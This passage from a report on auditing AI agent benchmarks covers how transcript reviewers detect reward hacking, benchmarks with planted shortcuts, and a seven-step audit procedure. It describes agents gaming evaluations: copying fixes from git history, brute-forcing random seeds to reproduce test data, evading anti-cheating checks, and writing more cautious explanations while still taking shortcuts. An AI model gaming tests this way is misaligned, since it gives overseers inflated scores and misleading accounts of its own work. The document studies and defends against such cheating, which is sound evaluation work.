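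If the same precision and recall held for all 494 passing runs, about 406 of them (82%) would involve copying. This is a rough guess, because a sample of 38 cases is compatible with a recall between about 61% and 87%.

The precision would be lower on a benchmark where shortcuts are rare. Two false alarms in 12 honest runs is a rate of 17%. If only 5% of runs took a shortcut, a detector with that rate would produce about four false findings for every correct one. HackDetect's false alarm rate is clearly lower on some benchmarks, since it flagged nothing in 820 runs on other tests. It also matched all 21 human labels on a sample from MLS-Bench that included runs where the agent had read a hidden file without using it. To learn its error rates on a new benchmark, an evaluator would have to label some of the runs by hand.

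In *BenchShield*, Zheng and colleagues measured recall on a different task, finding flaws by reading a benchmark's files before any agent runs. They collected exploits that agents had used and checked whether each tool had identified every step. Over five attempts, their own tool found 77% to 100% of the complete exploits on three benchmarks. BenchJack found 94% on one benchmark but only 23% and 25% on the other two. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to BenchJack, because Zheng and colleagues turned off its exploit writing and translated its findings into their own categories. Still, an auditor who needs only one exploit to break a benchmark could easily miss most of the ways agents will break it.

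### Measuring how much a leak adds

Shao and colleagues could calculate score inflation in only five cases, where they had a score with the shortcut and a suitable score without it:

| Case | Score inflation |
|---|---|
| WildClawBench: full marks for an empty summary | 1.00 |
| *EdgeBench*: code moved to where the anti-cheating check didn't apply | 0.859 |
| *EdgeBench*: hidden answers reconstructed from feedback | 0.835 |
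| Causal discovery: variables listed in causal order | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science: answers copied from the source paper | 0.447 |

An average of these figures would not describe a typical benchmark, because three of the five cases are constructed probes or come from a benchmark's development. The figures also apply only to the affected runs, so the effect on a benchmark's total score would usually be smaller, as it was in the *Glasseek* experiment.

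The Frontier Science figure is less direct than the others. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the remaining runs averaged 0.403. Shao and colleagues describe the difference as the effect of removing access to the answer, but the two groups may also differ in other ways. Blocking the papers and rerunning the same agents would be a better test.

### Planting shortcuts on purpose

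A hand label is only someone's opinion about what an agent did. *BAITBENCH* reduced this problem by planting its own shortcuts, so it was known where each one was and that it would fail on new data.

In one task, each row of data belongs to an entity, such as a user. The number to predict is the sum of a learnable pattern, a random offset for that entity, and noise. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can work out each entity's offset from the training answers. This doesn't help on the hidden test, which has new entities. An agent can also ignore the offsets and learn the pattern. In a second task, each public test row has near-copies in the training data with the same answer. The third is the coin-flip task, which has no pattern to learn.

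A large drop in performance from the public tests to the hidden ones is good evidence that an agent took the shortcut. On the first two tasks, the typical prediction error rose by 1.005 in runs judged to be reward hacking and by 0.012 in the others. But 72% of the runs judged honest also did at least slightly worse on the hidden data, so someone has to decide how large a drop counts as evidence.

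Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, made that decision and agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs. Both could see the hidden scores, so the match between their verdicts and the drops is not independent confirmation. On the coin-flip task, GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0% of runs and Claude flagged 11.7%. They agreed on 86.4% of those runs, but random flagging at the same rates would produce about 72% agreement.

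People also labelled some of the runs, mostly ones that were hard to judge. Each model matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases. When the two models agreed, they matched the human label in 18 of 23, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee that they are right. They presumably judge ordinary runs more accurately.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* doesn't need a judge. The solution to each task is in a folder that agents are told not to explore, and the benchmark logs every time an agent reads or changes the planted files. The logs are excellent evidence of whether an agent accessed those files, but an agent that passes by any other shortcut counts as honest.

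### An audit that reached no conclusion

Yang and colleagues audited nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each consisting of a benchmark and the agents that take it. They rated three possible channels for a leak as open, partial, closed or unknown. The model may have seen the answers in training, the agent may be able to look them up during the test, or the software around the test may reveal them.

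None of the 27 channels was rated "closed". That rating required complete evidence against a leak, and missing records counted as unknown, so some of the 27 may not have leaked. Yang and colleagues confirmed incidents in four configurations, all involving the software around the test. Identifying these incidents also took some judgment. Before discussing their ratings, the two raters had agreed on 77% of the detailed questions but on only four of the nine about incidents.

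They then used their matched pairs of issues to test whether models find the right file more often on SWE-bench Verified than outside it, a possible sign of memorisation. Each model could name up to three files. They excluded pairs in which an issue gave the file away, and one pair that described the same problem twice, which left 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 named a correct file for 71% of the benchmark issues and 61% of the others. The gap was 10 points, with a 95% interval from −3 to +23.

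Yang and colleagues draw no conclusion from this gap because the interval includes zero. The 100 pairs also come from only ten software projects, and giving each project equal weight widens the interval to between −12 and +33. GPT-4.1's first guess showed a gap of 16 points, with an interval from +2 to +30. But the researchers had chosen the three-guess measure in advance, and the first-guess result became inconclusive when they weighted the projects equally.

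Even a clear gap would not prove memorisation, because the issues in SWE-bench Verified were selected for being well specified, which could make the right file easier to find. But the comparison issues were also public before GPT-4.1's training cutoff, and if the model had memorised those too, the comparison would understate the effect of memorisation.

The study was also too small to rule out an effect. By a rough calculation, it would need about 350 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a real 10-point gap. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues, and half the pairs contained a file name, so even the whole benchmark would leave only about 250 pairs.

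A second test asked whether the models could reproduce the official fix. Yang and colleagues first compared their scoring program with human labels. The program found only one of GPT-4.1's three real reproductions and neither of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's two. Both of the DeepSeek answers it flagged were false alarms. Relying on its results might have made reproduction look rare, and because of these errors the researchers did not use them to judge whether the models had memorised the fixes.

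### Long transcripts

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 examples from six public datasets. The best was right more than 93% of the time. But on the two datasets of agents using tools over many steps, the four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate and caught a much smaller share of the real cases. These datasets differ from the others in several ways, so length may not be the only cause.

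Quan and colleagues also left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens, so their results may not hold for long agent runs. The model judge that Kouremetis and colleagues used on Cybench had trouble with long transcripts. Reading only the beginning and end wouldn't solve this, because in the exploits that Zheng and colleagues studied, the first attempt typically came 60% of the way through the run, after the agent had done some legitimate work.

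Tests of detectors can also leak. Quan and colleagues trained a small model to detect reward hacking and measured its AUROC, the chance that it rates a random case of reward hacking as more suspicious than a random honest one. The model scored 0.997 on new examples from the datasets it had trained on, but averaged 0.895 on datasets left out of its training. Part of the higher score may come from learning each dataset's format and templates.

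### Code and reasoning that look innocent

Some shortcuts are hard to spot even in a short transcript. In another of Shao and colleagues' constructed probes, an agent repeatedly had to choose between options with unknown rewards. It tried about 200,000 random seeds until it found one that exactly reproduced the first round of data, then used that seed to work out the best choice in every round. It scored 1.0, compared with about 0.4 for an honest method. The program opened no private files, and anyone who did not know how the test generated its data would have seen what looked like a very good solution.

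Shao and colleagues rank this kind of shortcut as the hardest to detect and copying a public answer as the easiest. They attributed 303 of the 352 misleading scores they classified by cause (86%) to copied public answers. Since a detector is more likely to find the easy cases, the true share may be lower.

What an agent writes about its work is not a reliable guide to leaks either. In *BAITBENCH*, 681 runs were flagged by both judges. The agent identified the shortcut or questioned its method in 59% of these runs, but described the method as invalid or questionable in only 17%. A prompt that stressed valid results made such admissions more common even among agents that took the shortcut both with and without the prompt, so it changed what these agents wrote without stopping them from taking the shortcut.

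Removing an agent's reasoning from the transcript usually makes detection a little harder. In *Terminal Wrench*, a judge's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.92. In Quan and colleagues' tests, AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.950 for one of the best detectors and rose for a much smaller one. When the better detector saw only the reasoning, its AUROC was 0.645, so most of the evidence was in the agents' actions.

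For *OWE-Bench*, Cole and colleagues counted a run only if the agent's commands showed that it was trying to exploit the test. They did not require the agent to state that purpose, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they reveal. They also left out 11 borderline cases. Including them would have raised the rate from 1.3% to about 1.7%.

### Missing records

A transcript shows what the agent did, but often not which files the grader read or where the score came from. Zheng and colleagues recorded both in 144 runs and used the records to distinguish honest runs from exploits. Their system reached a verdict in 87.5% of the runs and was right in 96% of those. It never certified an exploit as honest.

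A language model that judged runs from only the task, the transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. Calling all 144 runs honest would have been right 58% of the time, so missing records probably can't fully explain the model's low accuracy. Zheng and colleagues also chose tasks that required evidence from the run itself to judge, so the difference may be smaller on other tasks.

Outside auditors often don't have the transcript. After several incidents of cheating, Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* required full transcripts for every passing run. This lets others check how an agent passed, but the rule doesn't cover failed runs, so auditors may still be unable to tell how often agents tried a shortcut that didn't work.

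## What would a full audit of an evaluation consist of?

No published standard covers every kind of leak. The seven-step audit described here is a new proposal that combines methods researchers have mostly used separately.

An invented benchmark of 400 tasks can illustrate a full audit. In 300 tasks, an agent repairs a bug in a real software project, and a grader runs hidden tests on the result. In the other 100, the agent explains a piece of code, and a language-model judge compares the explanation with one from a reference system. The agent can use the internet to install software. It passes 248 tasks, or 62%.

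The costs in the table assume that one run of all 400 tasks costs $2,000 and an hour of skilled work costs $100. They also depend on guesses about how long each step takes.

| Step | Leak it catches | Leak it misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the skill and list who can see and change what | Access that nobody meant to give | Access that the auditor doesn't know about | $2,000 |
| 2. Run a null agent and partial-input baselines | Free marks and cues in the questions | Shortcuts that need the whole task | $2,000 |
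| 3. Have an attacker seek a score without solving anything | Ways to copy answers or fool the grader | Exploits that this attacker doesn't find | $10,000 |
| 4. Run the swap test on the judge | A recognisable style | Prearranged marks, and text that fools the judge | $10,000 |
| 5. Review transcripts of passes | Leaks that the agent used | Answers it remembered from training | $7,000 |
| 6. Close each leak and rerun the tasks | The amount that known leaks added to the score | Leaks that nobody has found | $16,000 |
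| 7. Publish the scores, the access rules and what nobody checked | Mistakes that outsiders can spot | Anything missing from the records | $2,000 |

The full audit costs about $50,000, or 25 times as much as running the test once. That is reasonable for a benchmark that many buyers rely on. For a smaller benchmark, doing the first two steps and reading some transcripts would reveal many of the same problems for much less.

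### List what everyone can reach

The auditor first writes down the target capability. For the repair tasks, it is fixing a bug that nobody has fixed yet, given a report and the project's code. She then lists what each party should be able to see and change:

| | Should see | Should be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The task, the code as it was on the day of the report, sites for downloading software | Its own copy of the code |
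| Grader | The finished code and the hidden tests | Scores on the repair tasks |
| Judge | The task and two unsigned explanations | Scores on the explanation tasks |

Next the auditor compares this list with what the models can actually reach. Information can leak in unexpected places. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Its error messages included a folder path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Researchers noticed this only later.

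An auditor can run a few internet searches to check whether solutions to the tasks are online. Yang and colleagues ran 40 searches about 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Seven led directly to the solution and another 23 led to part of it. All the searches used one service on one day, so the numbers are only a rough guide to what an agent could find.

To check the grader, the auditor can use the 30-question checklist that Wang and colleagues compiled from their eight classes of flaw. Reviewers using it ask of everything the grader reads, "what if the agent controlled this?" She can stop when she knows where each input comes from and whether the agent could have altered it. In the example, she finds that the project folders still contain the git history, including the later fixes.

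### Try to pass with too little information

The null agent submits an empty answer to each of the 400 tasks. Under the checklist, a task is flawed if this agent scores above zero on it. The agent scores zero on every task.

The auditor then gives a model the bug reports without the code. The model passes 12 tasks because their reports spell out the repair. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* describes similar reports in SWE-bench Verified, some of which list the files to change. She keeps these tasks because programmers get such reports at work, but she will mention them in the results.

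A baseline like this can also reveal answers that are easy to guess. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, models sometimes gave the correct p-value, "<0.05", without running the analysis. The auditor can stop when she has an explanation for every task that a baseline passes more often than chance.

### Pay someone to cheat

The attacker can be a person or an automated tool such as BenchJack. The main difficulty is knowing when to stop looking for exploits. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest setting a budget. In their example, an honest attempt costs $5 per task, and a benchmark counts as effectively secure if $10,000 of effort fails to break it. They reason that a high score is more likely to come from honest work if honest work costs less than the budget and cheating costs more. They describe cost as a coarse proxy for security and offer no guarantee.

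The attacker spends $1,500 and finds it can pass 280 of the 300 repair tasks by copying fixes from the git history. The auditor saves the remaining $8,500 for attacking the corrected evaluation.

A budget that was enough this year may be too small next year, because better models can find more exploits for the same money. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the check whenever the tasks, agents, harness or grader change.

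### Test the judge

The swap test applies only to the 100 explanation tasks. The auditor collects four pairs of explanations for each task, and experts confirm that the two in each pair are about equally good. This matching accounts for nearly all of the cost. A guesser then tries to identify which system wrote each explanation.

He is right in 207 of the 400 pairs, or 52%. Luck alone could easily produce this, so she stops. If he had been right in more than about 55% of the pairs, she would have had to work out how much a partial judge could add to the score.

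The judge could still score long answers too highly or follow instructions hidden in them. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends comparing a judge's verdicts with people's on a representative sample. The experts could do this while they match the pairs.

### Review the transcripts

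A language model can read all 248 passing transcripts and pick out suspicious ones for people to check. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes one such system. Several reviewer models each get the transcript, the score, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat. The list includes examples of what to count and what to ignore, and an "other" category for anything new. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and cites the relevant messages. CAISI counted a case if the average confidence was at least 5, and people then confirmed the cases where cheating succeeded.

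CAISI found it useful to start with reviewers that flag too many cases, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case the reviewers miss. Giving the reviewers the intended solutions made them much more reliable, especially on hacking challenges, where secret strings are hidden in many ways.

Suppose the system flags 50 of the 248 passes. If it is as accurate as HackDetect was on its hand-labelled sample, with a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.76, then:

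real cases among the flags = 50 × 0.94 = 47

all tainted passes = 47 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 62

solve rate = (248 − 62) ÷ 400 = 46.5%

Simply subtracting the 50 flags would give 49.5%, which is too high because the system misses more real cases than it invents.

The auditor can't safely borrow these error rates from another benchmark. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* tested how well two models could spot agents with improper access to answers. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.70, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.42. With 50 flags, GPT-5.4's rates would give a solve rate of 55%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's would give 43.5%.

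Performance also varied between benchmarks. In one, a simulated customer talks to a service agent. When the customer mentioned an order's tracking number, GPT-5.4 classed it as a leaked answer, although this was a normal part of the conversation.

To measure the error rates on her own benchmark, the auditor has people read all 50 flagged transcripts and a random 100 of the other 198. Dubois and colleagues advise not telling the readers which transcripts the system flagged. Suppose the readers confirm 47 of the flags and find 8 more cases in the random 100. That suggests about 16 cases among all 198, and 63 in total. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true total is probably between 55 and 70, which gives a solve rate between 44.5% and 48%. If that range is too wide for the decision at hand, she can read more of the remaining 98.

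### What a clean sample proves

An evaluator with less money might read only 100 randomly chosen transcripts. If she finds no leak, the rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate she would have a 5% chance of seeing no cases (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). If the reader misses some cases, the limit is higher:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ (transcripts read × recall)

If the review has a recall of 0.76, finding no shortcuts in 100 transcripts is consistent with a shortcut rate of up to about 4%. With a recall of 0.5, the limit is 6%. This calculation requires a random sample of transcripts, so it doesn't apply when reviewers read the shortest runs first, although that is a good way to find shortcuts.

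*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* uses the same reasoning to work out sample sizes:

| Aim | Transcripts needed |
|---|---|
| Rule out a rate above 5%, with people who catch 80% of cases | About 75, all clean |
| Rule out a rate above 5%, with a program that catches half | About 120, all clean |
| Estimate a rate below 10% to within 5 points | About 200 |
| Estimate recall to within roughly 10 points | About 100 confirmed cases |

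The last target is the hardest to reach. If one transcript in ten contains a case, an auditor would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find 100 cases. A single run of the invented benchmark produces only about 62 tainted passes, so it could not supply 100.

### Plant some leaks

The auditor can create more known cases by planting leaks: answer files added to copies of 40 tasks. Each file contains a *canary*, a random hidden value that an honest agent has no reason to see. Abdelnabi and colleagues propose canaries as an alarm, because an agent that repeats one must have reached a place it shouldn't have. Here the auditor also uses them to identify which cases the transcript reviewers should have caught.

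Planting an answer doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, models given the solutions often worked honestly anyway, and some failed. Reviewers caught nearly every case in which the model was told to reveal that it had the answer, but real cheating is rarely so obvious. Recall measured on planted leaks is therefore probably higher than recall on real cheating.

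Even perfect readers would miss some problems, because a remembered answer may leave no trace and weak tests can pass a repair that is honest but wrong. Wang and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit in which more than half of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that could accept incorrect solutions. The auditor also needs the grader's records, because Zheng and colleagues could connect almost no exploit attempt to the score using a run's ordinary records.

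### Close the leaks and run it again

The auditor deletes the git history and limits internet access to sites for downloading software. CAISI now runs its own coding evaluations fully offline. In its hacking evaluations, it allows software installation and access to approved sites.

She then reruns all 400 tasks, and the agent passes 206, or 51.5%. The leaks therefore added about 10.5 points to the original score. The estimate from the solve rate was 15.5 points, but the agent can apparently do about 20 of the 62 tainted tasks without help.

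The result of a single rerun depends heavily on chance. In the Cybench experiment, the result on a task changed between prompts 18.9% of the time even when neither run involved a shortcut. If the same rate applied here, the 10.5 points would have a margin of error of about 4 points. Running both versions four times would halve that margin, and these seven extra runs account for most of the cost of this step.

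A repair can also break a task, so that honest work fails. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) deals with this by counting a program as a confirmed exploit only if it passes the weak grader but fails the strict one, and also contains a known trick, such as code that makes every comparison come out equal. An auditor can also check that each task's official solution still passes after the repair.

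She can stop when shortcuts appear in transcripts of the new runs no more often than she has decided to accept, and the attacker has spent the remaining $8,500 without success. If the attacker keeps succeeding, the benchmark probably needs a new design.

### Publish enough for others to check

The published result lists the 62% pass rate, the 46.5% solve rate with its range, and the 51.5% from the repaired version. A buyer can then see how much the original score depended on the leaks and what the agent could do without them.

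Evaluators should report the access rules alongside the scores. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this from transcripts the others had posted, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify either setting.

The auditor can show what she did not check by using the four labels from Yang and colleagues: open, partial, closed and unknown. Their rule is that missing evidence never counts as "closed". The fixes in the example are public. If she doesn't know whether they appeared before the model's training ended, she would have to label that channel "partial", even though the rest of the audit went well.

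The auditor should also keep the records behind each number and publish enough of them for an outsider to recalculate it. Shao and colleagues list the agent's commands, the files and web addresses it opened, the submitted work, and the grader's output. Cole and colleagues released every exploit attempt they counted on *OWE-Bench*, with its score, along with the borderline cases they left out, so a reader who defines an exploit differently can recount.

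### What evaluators have adopted

Evaluators already use several parts of this audit, mostly voluntarily. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) responds to a NIST draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on that draft. It tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, keep full logs, switch off the internet where a task doesn't need it, scan transcripts for cheating, and check their scanners against human labels. The Network does not ask for a null agent or an attacker, and it leaves the problems specific to testing agents to other documents.

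According to the same guidance, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An undetected leak would undermine internal validity, but a requirement to demonstrate validity doesn't specify which checks an evaluator should run.

Transcript review is probably the most widely adopted part of an audit. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes its work with AISI and others on a shared method. It also describes Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI built with Meridian Labs. SWE-bench publishes logs of the runs on its leaderboard, so when people learned that agents could read the git history, they could check how much this had affected earlier scores.

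Private tests are also becoming more common. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports on a NIST programme that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that process both images and text.

### Secrecy and outside checking

Private tasks keep answers out of training data and search results, but outsiders then have to trust the evaluator, because they can't run an attacker against a hidden grader and publishing transcripts of successful runs would give away the answers.

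CAISI suggests releasing data on a representative subset. Suppose the auditor publishes 100 of her 400 tasks and keeps the rest private. Outsiders can inspect those 100 for flaws, and a fault in the shared grader would probably show up there, but they could miss a fault that affects only a few of the private tasks. The auditor can also check later for memorisation by comparing scores on the public and private tasks, but this check is weak. For a model that passes about half the tasks, the gap would have to exceed roughly 11 points to be unlikely to arise by chance.

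Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest combining a stable set of tasks with a live set drawn from recent events. The stable tasks allow comparisons over time, while the live ones are too new to have many published solutions. Live scores are harder to compare across years because the difficulty may change. Each new live set also needs its own audit.

Publishing a flaw creates a similar problem, since it warns people who rely on the scores but also shows others how to cheat. Wang and colleagues have released BenchJack, which both benchmark makers and cheats can use. A sensible compromise is to tell the benchmark's makers first and publish the working exploit only after they have fixed the flaw. The auditor should still announce at once that existing scores may be inflated, because buyers may already be using them. Solution files help reviewers spot shortcuts but could end up in training data, so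 CAISI similarly proposes that evaluators could share them only on request.

Closing leaks also makes a test less realistic. Working programmers can search the internet, so an offline test may underrate an agent that is good at finding documentation. The auditor could run a second version with full internet access on bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so that there is no published fix to copy. Someone would have to write and check the hidden tests for each bug, which takes far more work than reusing old repairs.
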